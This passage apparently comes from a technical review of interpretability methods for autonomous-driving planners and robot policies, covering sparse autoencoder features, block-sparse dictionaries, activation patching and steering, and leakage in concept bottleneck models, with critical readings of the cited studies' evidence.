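Training produces a list of numbered directions, which people then name, usually by looking at the scenes in which each feature is strongest. If the top 50 all show a van ahead, a researcher might call the feature "van ahead". Gao and colleagues describe how this goes wrong in language models. One feature was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but the explanation "the word stop" received a high score because the scoring method rewarded covering the feature's activity more than it penalised false predictions. They add that the problem gets worse in larger SAEs, whose features are more specific. A driving feature that responds only to white vans in shade could be named "van ahead" in the same way.

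For models that act, researchers can interpret a feature by comparing its activity with video, as Aiden Swann and colleagues did in an earlier study of robot policies. Jin and colleagues object that this takes effort for every feature, and that a feature which is active while the robot grasps something need not have caused the grasp. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) reduces the effort by having people audit only a sample of features. A classifier then sorts the rest into types using seven summary numbers for each feature, such as how many episodes it appears in and how long it stays on, but these types don't show what each feature represents.

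Clustering produces groups of features, so each name applies to a group instead of a single feature. Gagvani and colleagues labelled each of their four groups with the most common route instruction in its top 50 scenes and with whether the average speed was high or low. Three route instructions and two speed levels allow only six possible names, none of which can describe an object in the scene, such as a van. The image alone accounted for only 14.3% of the variation in the features, and its interactions with the route and the car's past motion accounted for another 18.5%.

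Comparing features with labelled images is more objective because the labels exist before anyone looks at the features, but it works only for concepts that someone has defined. The best match among thousands of features may be a coincidence, so researchers have to check it on new scenes. A feature may also match the label "car" because it responds to something that usually appears with cars, such as the dark shadow underneath them.

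If a planner is built on a language model, researchers can also translate its internal vectors into words using the model's own output vocabulary. Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) tried this in *What Do They See?* on Alpamayo 1, a driving model from NVIDIA. They used an image generator to remove one object at a time from 210 nuScenes front-camera images, which gave 3,062 pairs of images. If the vectors covering a bus encoded the word "bus", the probability of that word should fall when the bus is removed. The changes were tiny, around 0.00001, and for buses the probability rose. Panda and colleagues conclude that the model encodes geometry and relations instead of object categories. Their result supports only the narrower claim that the categories can't be read from the vectors using the output vocabulary. A probe or an SAE might still find them, but the paper reports no SAE features, although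 it lists SAEs among its tools.

The same image pairs show that it is hard to attribute a plan to single objects. Removing a red light moved the average planned path by 0.76 m, compared with 0.23 m for a green one, which makes sense. But when the researchers repeated the test with different random seeds, only 39.7% of the objects ranked among the three most influential stayed in the top three. In one scene, the most influential object was a tennis racket. Panda and colleagues infer that the model rarely relies on a single object. Some of the instability may be noise, because Alpamayo 1 samples its paths at random and was given unusual inputs, with one still image and every other camera blanked.

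In about 17% of cases, removing an object changed the path's accuracy by more than the median but changed the last vector that the language model passes to the path generator by less than the median. If the two changes were unrelated, 25% of cases would fall into this group, so this is only modest evidence that some information reaches the path generator without passing through that vector. An SAE trained on that vector could not describe such information.

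### Blocks for quantities that vary continuously

An SAE feature has a fixed direction and varies only in strength. This suits a concept like "red light", which is present or absent, better than the position of a van. As the van moves, the latent vector may trace a curve through several dimensions. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (Swann, Jacobs et al., 2026) shows that an SAE covers such a curve with several features, each active on one stretch of it. An engineer would then find separate features for "van at 10 m" and "van at 20 m" and have to work out that both represent the van's position.

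A block-sparse featuriser replaces each direction with a block of a few directions that it switches on or off together:

$$\hat h=\sum_{b} D_b\, s_b$$

The columns of $D_b$ are the block's directions, and $s_b$ is a short list of numbers instead of a single strength. The magnitude of $s_b$ shows how strongly the block is active, and its orientation can show which variant is present, such as near or far. The rotation problem still applies within the block, so a researcher can name the block but not its individual numbers.

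### Three driving world models and a scene graph

The most extensive test of such dictionaries in driving is *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, November 2026). It covers DriveLaW, DriveWAM and SimWAM, three world models that also plan a path. The team froze the models and recorded the visual vectors that each one uses to plan, at three layers per model. Each vector describes one cell of a coarse grid over the image, which has 8 by 14 cells in DriveWAM. The larger of the team's two training sets had 68,538 scenes from NAVSIM.

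On each of the nine layers, the researchers trained three kinds of SAE with 4,096 features and four kinds of dictionary with 1,024 blocks of up to four directions, so the total number of directions was the same. Their method, spatialBSF, lets a block contribute to neighbouring grid cells, which suits large objects such as roads. After a first reconstruction, it scores whatever is missing and chooses its blocks one more time.

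The two-number example shows why a correction can help. The first pass missed the red light and left an error of (0, 0.87). Scoring this error gives 0 for the vehicle, 0.75 for the red light and −0.75 for the pedestrian. The SAE adds these scores to the first ones and keeps the vehicle at 1.5 and the red light at 0.75, which reduces the squared error from 0.75 to 0.19.

To check what the features mean, Tao and colleagues built EARS-Graph, a set of 300 front-camera images from 50 drives in four cities. For each image, a graph lists the lanes, vehicles and traffic lights and how they relate, such as which car is in which lane. The graphs used for scoring came from maps and detection software. People checked only selected graphs, in a revised version meant for release.

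Eleven tasks use these graphs. Four test whether a single feature or block is active in the right part of the image, for cars, trucks and buses, roads, and traffic lights. The score is

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

where $TP$ is the area that the feature correctly highlights, $FP$ the area it highlights wrongly and $FN$ the area it misses. Five tasks concern relations, such as whether one car is ahead of another or in the same lane. Two concern states, namely whether a light is red or green and whether a car is moving. The agreement index is the average over all eleven. The table gives the results for the full dataset, averaged over the nine layers, with activity measured by its strength.

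| Method | Variance recovered | Agreement index | Localisation (one unit) | Relations | States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SAE | 0.680 | 0.540 | 0.238 | 0.714 | 0.708 |
| Nested SAE | 0.668 | 0.567 | 0.337 | 0.701 | 0.690 |
| Archetypal SAE | 0.638 | 0.537 | 0.213 | 0.714 | 0.746 |
| Plain blocks | 0.751 | 0.577 | 0.329 | 0.712 | 0.738 |
| Blocks with perpendicular directions | 0.744 | 0.587 | 0.331 | 0.724 | 0.761 |
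| spatialBSF | 0.755 | 0.589 | 0.348 | 0.724 | 0.735 |
| spatialBSF with blocks of varying size | 0.747 | 0.582 | 0.337 | 0.725 | 0.715 |

The nested SAE trains short lists of features inside longer ones. Motzkus and Bernhard explain that this makes the short lists capture general features, while the longer lists add specific ones. The archetypal SAE keeps its feature directions close to mixtures of real latent vectors.

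Blocks did better than the plain SAE on both main measures, but the comparison of variance favours them because each method could use 64 units per grid cell, which is 64 numbers for an SAE and 256 for a dictionary of four-dimensional blocks. The differences among the block methods are too small to be meaningful, given that Tao and colleagues trained each dictionary with only one random seed.

The agreement index is also weaker evidence about named features than it seems, because only four of its eleven tasks, the localisation ones, test single units. The other seven use the whole reconstruction, so they resemble ordinary probes, and guessing would score 0.5 on six of them. About four fifths of the difference between the plain SAE and spatialBSF comes from localisation. Some samples are also very small. The test images contained 17 usable traffic lights, five of them red.

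Localisation was weak even at its best. A score of 0.35 can mean that a feature highlights an area as large as the object, but only 35% of that area lies on the object. The average also combines very different scores for different types of object. With dictionaries trained on the smaller set of 800 scenes, spatialBSF scored 0.65 for roads, 0.32 for cars, 0.23 for trucks and buses, and 0.05 for traffic lights.

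The coarse grid accounts for part of this. If a traffic light fills a tenth of a grid cell, a feature that picks exactly the right cell still scores only 0.18. But the test was lenient in counting only images that contained the object, so a "traffic light" feature could also be active on roads without traffic lights and lose no points.

### Why better reconstruction did not bring better names

The nested SAE recovered slightly less variance than the plain one but agreed better with the labels, especially on localisation. Blocks of varying size recovered much more variance than the nested SAE, but both scored 0.337 on localisation. Progress in reconstructing the latent vector need not help with naming its features, or vice versa, for at least two reasons.

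First, the loss measures squared error over the whole image, so roads and buildings dominate it because they fill most of the picture. A distant traffic light affects few grid cells, so a dictionary can omit it while barely increasing the loss, much as the two-number example kept 75% of the squared length without the red light.

Second, the loss does not depend on how a dictionary divides information among its features. A dictionary with one feature for "car" and a dictionary with ten features for cars in ten positions can give equally good reconstructions, but only the first scores well on a test of whether a single feature detects every car.

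Further training of spatialBSF supported the same conclusion. When Tao and colleagues retrained only the encoder to make a better first guess, the agreement index rose from 0.589 to 0.594, although the final reconstruction error grew by 2.5%. Retraining the whole model improved the first guess more but lowered the index to 0.583. These changes are small, and the researchers had already used the 66 test images during development.

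### Two avoided collisions

Tao and colleagues also used the labels to choose which blocks to edit. They looked for scenes in which SimWAM's plan led to a collision in simulation, then edited blocks that had scored well for cars or roads.

In the first scene, the car was heading for a box truck. Block 460 at layer 15 had the best localisation score for cars, 0.38, and was most active on the rear ends of vehicles. Adding a direction within this block slowed the car, and it avoided the truck. In the second scene, the researchers removed block 952 at layer 7, which ranked third for roads. The car slowed, took a different line and avoided a UPS truck, making about 75% of the reference progress. Both plans passed the other driving checks with three different random seeds.

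The result is promising but only weakly supports the blocks' names. In the first scene, the researchers added a direction they had fitted on another scene to slow the car without moving it sideways, so it is unsurprising that it slowed the car again. Three random directions within the same block did not prevent the collision, so the choice of direction mattered, but this does not show that the car slowed because the model represented a vehicle more strongly. The edit also worked when applied outside the truck's part of the image. In the second scene, one of three random rotations of the edit also avoided the collision.

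The edits were also 10.3 and 2.5 times as large as the original activations of the whole layer. Removing a block can have such a large effect because contributions partly cancel. If two of them are 5 and −4, their sum is 1, and removing the first changes the sum by five times its original size. After such large edits, the planner is working with vectors unlike any it received in training, and a car might slow down for reasons unrelated to the block's name.

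Both scenes came from the data used to train the dictionaries, and the researchers chose the edits after trying many. For SimWAM, they began with 96 candidate blocks and varied the strength, direction, image region and combination of blocks. Each test covered one four-second plan with no re-planning, and other vehicles followed their recorded paths. Running the same search on randomly chosen blocks would show how much the labels contributed.

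The results were less encouraging on a larger set of 16 collisions, eight each from SimWAM and the planning version of DriveLaW. With the random seed used to select the edits, 15 edits removed the collision and 10 passed every driving check. Across three seeds, 11 edits removed the collision every time and six passed every check every time. For DriveLaW, six of the eight edits consistently prevented the collision but only two consistently passed the other checks, so several edits replaced a crash with another driving fault.

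### A cleaner test on robot arms

Swann and colleagues compared SAEs and blocks on MolmoAct2, a robot control model, using about 52 million latent vectors. In their main test, they placed two objects at opposite ends of a table and told the robot to pick up one. They searched for the smallest set of features that would make the robot reach for the other object, then tested this set on new scenes. The score is the set's effect as a share of the effect of swapping in complete activations.

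| What the features represent | Blocks needed | Effect recovered | SAE features needed | Effect recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The object named in the instruction | 2.15 | 83.8% | 3.50 | 81.9% |
| The objects in the image | 20.40 | 84.6% | 36.25 | 97.3% |
| The target's location | 1.00 | 99.7% | 1.00 | 98.2% |

Using blocks left the researchers with fewer items to name but did not clearly improve control. Each block has three numbers, so the 20.4 blocks in the second row contain about 61 numbers, more than the 36 SAE features that recovered a larger effect. For the target's location, one SAE feature did almost as well as one block.

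Swann and colleagues also traced a block associated with recovering from failed attempts back to the training data. Masking about 1.4% of the training tokens removed that behaviour. For a car, a comparable analysis might identify the recordings that led it to stop too late behind vans.

The robot test is more convincing than the two avoided collisions because the features had to work in scenes that the researchers had not used to choose them. Its outcome is also more specific, since the arm reaches for one object or the other, whereas a car can slow down for many reasons. To test whether a driving feature is correctly named "vehicle ahead", researchers would need pairs of scenes in which that explanation predicts a different path from the others.

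## Changing a feature and measuring the planned path

Changing a feature can show whether it affects the planned path. A probe cannot show this, because it also detects information the planner doesn't use. Researchers run the planner on a scene, change one feature inside the network, run the remaining layers and compare the new path with the original. Tao and colleagues did this when they edited blocks to avoid two collisions. How strongly such a result supports the name given to a feature depends on the kind and size of the edit and the scenes tested.

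### Ablation, steering and patching

Let $h$ be the latent vector, $s_i$ the strength of feature $i$, $d_i$ its direction, and $f(h)$ a property of the planned path, such as the car's speed after two seconds. Ablation removes the feature, and its effect is

$$\Delta_{\text{ablation}}=f(h)-f\big(h-(s_i-c)\,d_i\big)$$

Zero ablation switches the feature off by setting $c=0$. Mean ablation sets $c$ to the feature's average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, slightly prefer the mean because zero has no special meaning for most numbers in a network. Zero is more meaningful for SAE features, since most of them are off in most scenes. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean ablation removes only information that varies across the dataset. If nearly every recording shows a car ahead, setting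 "vehicle ahead" to its average leaves most of that information in place.

Steering adds a chosen amount $\tau$ of a direction $v$:

$$\Delta_{\text{steering}}=f(h+\tau v)-f(h)$$

It shows what the planner would do if the feature were stronger or weaker, including in scenes where the feature is normally absent.

Activation patching copies a feature's strength from one scene into another. Suppose scene $A$ contains a stopped van and scene $B$ is the same road without it. The patched vector for the empty road is

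$$h_B'=h_B+(s_i^A-s_i^B)\,d_i$$

If copying the feature's strength from the van scene into the empty-road scene makes the car slow down, the feature is sufficient to cause braking on that empty road. Copying the strength in the other direction tests whether the feature is necessary for braking in the van scene.

Heimersheim and Nanda stress that these two tests can disagree. A planner might brake only when "vehicle ahead" and "gap closing" are both strong. Copying either one into the empty road then changes nothing, while removing either one from the van scene stops the braking. If a van or a red light is enough by itself, copying "vehicle ahead" into the empty road causes braking, but removing it from a scene that contains both changes nothing. A researcher might then wrongly conclude that the planner ignores vans. Networks can also partly compensate for a removed component. Heimersheim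 and Nanda cite a finding from *The Hydra Effect* (2023) that when researchers ablated one component of a language model, other components restored about 70% of the lost effect.

To test whether named features together account for a decision, researchers can also replace everything else with values from other scenes instead of averages.

### How an unnatural edit can mislead

All three methods can produce a latent vector that the network would never compute from real input. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that three common techniques, including replacing a layer's vectors with their SAE reconstructions, shifted language models' latent vectors away from their usual values. Such a shift is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but it can mislead researchers if it activates a part of the network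 that ordinary inputs don't.

The earlier two-number example shows how. There, $z_1$ controlled braking and $z_2$ was a copy, with a correlation of 0.9, that nothing used. Suppose the planner also has a part that reacts only when the copy is much larger than the original:

$$a=-z_1-3\max(0,\;z_2-z_1-1.5)$$

The difference $z_2-z_1$ exceeds 1.5 in fewer than 1 in 2,000 natural scenes, so $z_2$ has almost no effect on driving. If a researcher takes an average scene, where both numbers are zero, and raises $z_2$ by 2, the acceleration falls from 0 to −1.5. The car brakes, as the label "closing speed" predicts, but the condition that causes this braking almost never occurs on the road.

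Using values from real scenes makes this less likely, which is why *The Hydra Effect* calls it probably the most principled form of ablation. The problem can still occur, however. For example, if a network's natural vectors fill a circle of radius 1, combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. It therefore helps to make random edits of the same size and check that they do not have the same effect.

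*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that changing the metric or the method of corrupting the input can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

### Control vectors in motion forecasting

Some of the clearest results from editing latent features come from motion forecasting models, which predict where a road user will go over the next few seconds. They are simpler to study than end-to-end planners because they receive past positions, map lines and traffic-light states instead of camera images. However, they don't plan a path for the car to drive, so a successful edit changes only a forecast.

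In *Words in Motion*, Taş and Wagner (2025) built control vectors for three such models. For speed, they paired hidden states from slow road users (below 25 km/h) with those from fast ones (above 50 km/h), subtracted one from the other, and used principal component analysis to find the main direction of the differences. They made similar vectors for acceleration, turning (from left to right) and type of road user (from pedestrian to vehicle). To steer a forecast, they added $\tau$ times a vector to the hidden states at every past time step.

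On Waymo's motion dataset, the predicted speed changed almost in proportion to $\tau$ over a range of ±50%. After Taş and Wagner refined the vector with an SAE, $\tau=-50$ reduced the speed by roughly 50%, which makes the control easy to use. The SAE raised the correlation between $\tau$ and the change in speed only slightly, from 0.988 to 0.993.

They also imitated a region with slower traffic by halving the speeds in the recorded futures of the test set. The mean error of the best of six forecasts was 3.27 m without steering and 1.17 m with $\tau=-50$. This confirms the calibration, but the task suited the vector exactly. Stretching the model's unedited forecasts over twice the time might have worked just as well.

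The speed vector may represent more than speed, even though it controls speed smoothly. The angle between it and the pedestrian-to-vehicle vector was just 10.9 degrees, although two random directions in a 128-dimensional space would be nearly perpendicular. Because the cosine of 10.9 degrees is 0.98, adding the speed vector moves the features almost as far in the pedestrian-to-vehicle direction. Taş and Wagner expected this similarity, since vehicles move faster than pedestrians, but it means that the speed test supports the name "speed" barely more than the name "vehicle".

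*Interpretable Representation Learning for Motion Forecasting* (2026), a doctoral thesis by Wagner, one of the two researchers, reports several failures. A strong push towards the right made a left-turning car stop instead of turning right. Wagner suggests that the edit cancelled out the left turn in the car's recent motion. Another possible explanation is that the push to the right was also a push towards lower speed, since the left-to-right vector was about 123 degrees from the speed vector. With extreme settings, some forecast pedestrian paths became more winding than a U-turn.

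On a second dataset, Argoverse 2, the speed vector slowed the forecasts by at most 3%. A linear probe there classified speed correctly in 75% of cases, compared with 95% on Waymo's data, and Wagner concludes that precise control needs clearly separated features. Two datasets are weak evidence for a general rule, and separation alone does not ensure control. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), AI agents searched the SAEs of language models and found features that separated two sets of texts almost perfectly, but very few of these features steered the models reliably.

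In *Can I Trust My Trajectory Prediction Model?* (2025), Motzkus, Schlauch and colleagues started with SAE features instead of labelled pairs. They trained an SAE with 49,152 features on a small version of Wayformer, a forecasting model that Taş and Wagner also used. Only about 27,000 of the features ever activated. Running the model on the SAE's reconstruction moved its top forecast by 26 cm on average, which is small compared with the model's average error of 135 cm.

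The scenes that most strongly activated feature 6958 all showed left turns. When the researchers raised its strength in randomly chosen scenes, the forecasts shifted towards a left turn. Across the dataset, changing this feature moved the forecasts much further than changing the others in the comparison. That measurement doesn't include direction, so the evidence that the shift was to the left comes from example pictures.

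Motzkus and colleagues had to name features by hand. Some had no clear meaning, and one seemed to respond to a single recorded scenario. The researchers warn that an attacker who found an input that triggers feature 6958 could alter the forecast, though they did not build such an attack.

In both studies, changing a feature altered the forecasts broadly in line with the feature's name, apart from the failures that Wagner reports. But the names describe how a road user moves, not why. An engineer who finds "left turn" or "low speed" active knows what the model will predict, but not whether a van, a red light or an empty side street led to that prediction.

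### From features to scores in GTRS

Motzkus and Bernhard looked for such causes in two planners, GTRS and iPad. iPad repeatedly refines a small set of trajectory proposals. They placed their SAEs directly before the scoring module, where each proposal has its own vector. Edits at this layer can change which proposal scores highest, but they cannot add a better one.

They trained 12 SAEs on GTRS and measured EPDMS, here on a scale from 0 to 1, when the planner ran on each SAE's reconstruction. The ego-status column gives the average correlation between each ego-status variable and the feature that tracks it best.

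| SAE | Features | Active at once | Variance recovered | Ego-status match | EPDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original GTRS) | – | – | – | – | 0.524 |
| Top-K | 64 | 16 | 0.965 | 0.710 | 0.485 |
| Top-K | 128 | 32 | 0.981 | 0.757 | 0.418 |
| Top-K (chosen) | 256 | 64 | 0.995 | 0.845 | 0.497 |
| Top-K | 1,024 | 64 | 0.990 | 0.801 | 0.510 |
| Top-K | 1,024 | 128 | 0.992 | 0.760 | 0.552 |
| Nested | 1,024 | 128 | 0.996 | 0.785 | 0.524 |
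| Archetypal | 1,024 | 128 | 0.873 | 0.532 | 0.151 |

They chose the Top-K version with 256 features because it had no dead features and represented ego status best. They found that larger SAEs spread information about ego status over more features and had a higher risk of memorising individual scenes. The choice is reasonable, but it favours a dictionary that describes the car's own speed, acceleration and route, which the planner receives as inputs, rather than one with a clear feature for vans or traffic lights. The chosen SAE also uses a quarter of its features for every proposal, so a full explanation of one score would have 64 parts.

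The last column shows how sensitive GTRS is to small changes at this layer. All five Top-K versions recovered more than 96% of the variance, but the planner's score ranged from 0.418 to 0.552. With one version, the planner scored higher than the original, although nobody had edited any feature.

To connect features to the scoring outputs, Motzkus and Bernhard computed circuits, which are maps of the strongest links. They first estimated the influence of feature $i$ on output $k$ with a gradient:

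$$\alpha_{k,i}=\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial s_i}\,(s_i-\bar s_i)$$

Here $\bar s_i$ is the feature's average strength, so $\alpha_{k,i}$ approximates how much of the output is due to the feature's deviation from its average. This is fast but, like a gradient heat map, reliable only for small changes. The researchers therefore took the features with the highest estimates, set each one to its average in turn, and recomputed the outputs:

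$$I_{k,i}=\mathbb{E}\,\big|\,f_k(s)-f_k(s\ \text{with}\ s_i=\bar s_i)\,\big|$$

They kept a link if $I_{k,i}$ exceeded a set fraction of the strongest link to the same output.

This procedure probably makes circuits look denser than they are. Because the threshold is relative, every output keeps at least one link, even if no feature affects it much. Taking the absolute value also removes the information about whether a feature raises or lowers a score. Both points affect how to interpret the finding that "car ahead" features influence all of GTRS's outputs, even traffic light compliance. The design of the traffic-light output may also contribute to that link. It predicts the absence of a violation, so a scene without a traffic light gets the highest score, and the network doesn't need to detect a light to produce that score.

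The "car ahead" features had more influence on the collision-related outputs when the proposed path was likely to hit the car in front. This is better evidence for their name, because features that merely tracked busy streets would be less likely to show this pattern. The "car ahead" features therefore pass part of the intervention test. Motzkus and Bernhard did not test whether a set of named features could reproduce a decision without the other features.

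A feature's activity does not show whether it raises or lowers a path's score. In one scene, a feature for yellow road markings at left turns was strongly active, but it lowered the score of the path GTRS chose, which went straight on. An engineer who looked only at activity might have thought the feature raised that score.

One of Motzkus and Bernhard's firmest findings does not depend on naming features. When they removed iPad's rear camera, the SAE's features did not change, and they found no measurable gradient from the planner's output to that camera. NAVSIM penalises only collisions that the car causes, so using the rear view may do little to improve a planner's score. On a real road, a car needs that view to change lanes. Motzkus and Bernhard suspect that other models trained on NAVSIM also fail to use the rear camera, and suggest either dropping it or training the planner explicitly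 to use it.

### Three features removed from GTRS

Motzkus and Bernhard then tried to improve GTRS by switching features off. The circuits suggested that feature 177 had a negative influence on several outputs. Features 59 and 71 were closely correlated with it and also influenced several outputs. Setting all three to zero in every scene had the following effect:

| Measure | GTRS with SAE | Three features removed |
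|---|---|---|
| EPDMS | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Drivable area compliance | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Driving direction compliance | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Traffic light compliance | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Ego progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The new score is also well above the original planner's score of 0.524 without an SAE. NAVSIM's evaluator calculated these scores independently of GTRS's own predictions, so the edit did more than make the planner overrate its plans.

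The most likely explanation is that the car became more cautious. Its progress fell by 0.10, or about 16%, and in the example scenes, moderate paths that stay in lane replace fast, risky ones. Before the edit, about a quarter of the plans left the drivable surface, which reduces a plan's score to zero. Even a crude preference for slower paths could therefore have raised the average score considerably. Motzkus and Bernhard could have tested this by adding a simple speed penalty to the unedited planner.

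The experiment also lacks a control with randomly chosen features. This control matters because the five Top-K SAEs differed by up to 0.134 without any deliberate edit, more than the 0.096 gained by removing the three features. The paper does not describe separate sets of scenes for choosing the features and for testing the edit. If the researchers used the same scenes for both, the gain may be smaller on new ones.

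Motzkus and Bernhard call the result an improvement in closed-loop behaviour, but their introduction describes NAVSIM as an open-loop benchmark. The test therefore does not show the consequences of driving more slowly, such as getting stuck at a junction.

Even if the gain holds up, it does not usefully match a feature to a behaviour. The researchers chose the three features for their effect on the scores and did not name them, so we know that the planner scores better without them but not what they represent.

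### Image edits and feature edits in SMTS

In SMTS, Gagvani and colleagues tested more directly whether strengthening the features that respond to an edited image changes braking.

The SAE at the planner's last block has 384 features, 24 of them active at a time. The four groups of features that tend to be active together contain 161 of the 384. A different clustering method gave 94.3% of the features the same label, so the groups do not depend only on one choice of threshold.

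The groups indicate the route instruction, which is an input to the planner, with 98.3% accuracy overall. Accuracy is 99.8% for straight on, 92.9% for left and 86.4% for right. The groups therefore match the route in the two weaker senses, because they vary with it and it can be read from them.

To measure how much the features depend on the camera, the researchers ran 9,000 images with each of the three route instructions and two artificial motion histories, one for a stationary car and one for a car moving at about 6 m/s. They then divided the variation in the features among the inputs:

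| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Route instruction | 26.1% |
| Motion history | 24.0% |
| Route and motion history in combination | 16.9% |
| Image alone | 14.3% |
| Image in combination with the other inputs | 18.5% |

About two thirds of the variation therefore does not depend on the image. This resembles the ego-status shortcut, though the exact shares depend on the design. Many of the combinations were unnatural, such as an instruction to turn right where no road leads right, and they may have exaggerated the effect of the route. The image still matters, since the last two rows would be zero if the features only copied the other inputs.

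For the image edits, a vision-language model proposed one realistic change per scene, and an image generator made it. The researchers obtained 615 edited images from 1,000 scenes, including 193 green lights turned red, 145 added pedestrians and 46 added stop signs. These changes shifted particular features, and in one example a red light made the driving model plan a full stop instead of driving on. Some edits failed. The generator once deleted parked cars while adding a stop sign, so a feature that responded to that image might have been responding to the missing cars.

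The researchers then strengthened features directly:

$$s_i'=\max(0,\;s_i+\alpha\,\sigma_i),\qquad \alpha\in\{0,\,0.5,\,1,\,2\}$$

Here $\sigma_i$ reflects how much the feature normally varies when it is active. These edits are much closer to the feature's natural range than the ones Tao and colleagues needed. The baseline with $\alpha=0$ also passes through the SAE, so reconstruction errors do not count as an effect of steering.

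Agreement between image edits and feature steering was weak. The direction matched in 61% of cases, and the correlation was 0.172. Gagvani and colleagues do not state how many points the correlation covers, and with fewer than about 130 it would not be clearly different from zero. The test may also have been too harsh, because the researchers steered each feature in the 64 scenes where it was naturally most active, not in the scenes whose images they had edited. A "red light" feature that is already at its strongest may have little further effect.

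A feature's natural association with braking predicted the effect of changing that feature somewhat better. Across 270 features, the correlation between the two was 0.434, although their direction agreed in only 56.7% of cases. For sideways movement, the correlation was 0.686 and the direction agreed in 59.7% of cases. Correlations this high with so little agreement on direction suggest that a few features with large effects account for most of the relationship. For the curvature of the path, the correlation was −0.289 and the direction agreed in only 40.3% of cases, so a researcher who named features after the turns in which they are active would often have predicted the wrong effect.

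A group's name can be misleading about what a feature in it does. Feature 137 had the most reliable effect on braking. Strengthening it increased braking in all 64 of its scenes, by an average of 0.7 standard deviations. Yet it belongs to the group that Gagvani and colleagues labelled "high-speed straight driving". The feature might represent a reason to slow down from high speed, which would fit both facts, but that reason can't be identified from the group's label or the steering result.

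Some single features in SMTS thus reliably affect the path, and some respond to lights, signs and pedestrians. There is only weak evidence that the same features do both, which an intervention match for a named object, such as "red light", would require. The planner also generates and scores its proposals from the same latent vector, so steering a feature may have changed the proposals, the choice among them or both. All of these tests were open-loop.

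Finally, Gagvani and colleagues used the features to improve the planner. They trained a small network, called an adapter, to predict the error in each proposal's score and correct it, while the planner itself stayed fixed. Two control versions replaced the SAE features with other inputs:

| Input to the adapter | Reduction in path error | Average rank of the chosen proposal (out of 50) |
|---|---|---|
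| No adapter | – | 16.7 |
| Original latent vector | 2.74% | 16.2 |
| Untrained encoder of the same size, trained with the adapter | 2.86% | 16.1 |
| SAE features | 3.44% | 15.6 |

An adapter using the original latent vector gave 80% of the improvement, so most of the gain came from adding an adapter. SMTS has an average error of 1.40 m, so the SAE's advantage over the original vector is about one centimetre. The paper doesn't report the spread across training runs, so it is unclear whether this difference is reliable. The SAE may well make the information easier for the adapter to use, but the adapter works equally well with features that nobody can name.

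## Planners that must give their reasons: named concepts and language

Researchers who search a finished planner for features have to name them afterwards and check whether changing a feature has the effect its name suggests. Other researchers choose the names first and build a planner that bases its decision on them. The names can be a fixed list of concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle", each with a score, or a sentence that the model generates before it plans a path.

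### How a concept bottleneck works, and how it leaks

In a concept bottleneck model, an encoder $g$ turns the input $x$ into scores for a list of concepts, $\hat c=g(x)$, and a second network, the head, turns those scores into a decision, $\hat y=f(\hat c)$. People label the concepts in the training data, so each score has a name from the start. If the head receives only these scores, an engineer can trace every decision to named concepts. The engineer can also correct a wrong score and see how the decision changes.

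Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe three ways to train the two parts. Engineers can train them separately, giving the head the correct concept labels. They can train the encoder first and then fit the head to its predictions. Or they can train both together by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}}(g(x),c)+\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(f(g(x)),y)$$

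where $c$ holds the correct concept labels, $y$ is the correct decision and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count. Joint training has a side effect. The encoder can lower the task loss by storing extra information in the concept scores, as long as the scores still match their labels well enough. Researchers call this leakage.

A small driving example, adapted from a synthetic test by Parisini and colleagues, shows the consequences. Suppose a car should brake if there is a vehicle ahead or a red light, and the four possible scenes are equally common. Joint training might produce these scores for "vehicle ahead":

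| Scene | Correct label | Learned score | Should the car brake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vehicle, no red light | 0 | 0.1 | No |
| Red light only | 0 | 0.3 | Yes |
| Vehicle only | 1 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Vehicle and red light | 1 | 0.9 | Yes |

At a threshold of 0.5, the score matches the label in every scene, so the concept's accuracy is 100%. But a head that brakes whenever this one score exceeds 0.2 makes the right decision in every scene without using the concept "red light". An engineer who sees 0.3 at a red light with no vehicle ahead might correct the score to 0, and the car would then run the light.

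Parisini and colleagues measure this with a concepts-task leakage score:

$$\text{CTL}_i=\frac{\max\{\,I(\hat c_i;\,y)-I(c_i;\,y),\ 0\,\}}{H(y)}$$

The mutual information $I$ measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and the entropy $H(y)$ measures how uncertain the decision is before the concept is known. In the example, the correct label for "vehicle ahead" removes 38% of the uncertainty about braking and the learned score removes all of it, so the leakage is 0.62. A second score measures how much more information the learned concepts share with each other than the correct labels do. *CBM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for concept bottlenecks, also uses the first score.

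High concept accuracy doesn't rule out leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on images of simple shapes, and both predicted the concepts and the task perfectly. The researchers then gave each model's head the correct concept labels in place of the predicted scores. One head did as well as a head trained on correct labels from the start. The other, from a model trained with a tenth of the weight on concepts, fell 67 percentage points short. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) adds that leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't directly reduce a model's performance.

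According to *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), leakage occurs when the head receives unrounded scores, which can carry extra information. Rounding each score to 0 or 1 first removes most of the capacity for that information. If engineers also train the encoder and the head separately, the encoder's training does not encourage it to store anything else in the scores.

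*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a simple way to test, without information theory, whether a model relies on its concepts. The researchers shuffled the concept labels between images and retrained several models. A model that relies on its concepts should then do no better than chance. The model with rounded concepts stayed at or near chance, but another, LF-CBM, was almost as accurate as with the correct labels, because its head predicted the answer from continuous scores whose concept names were meaningless.

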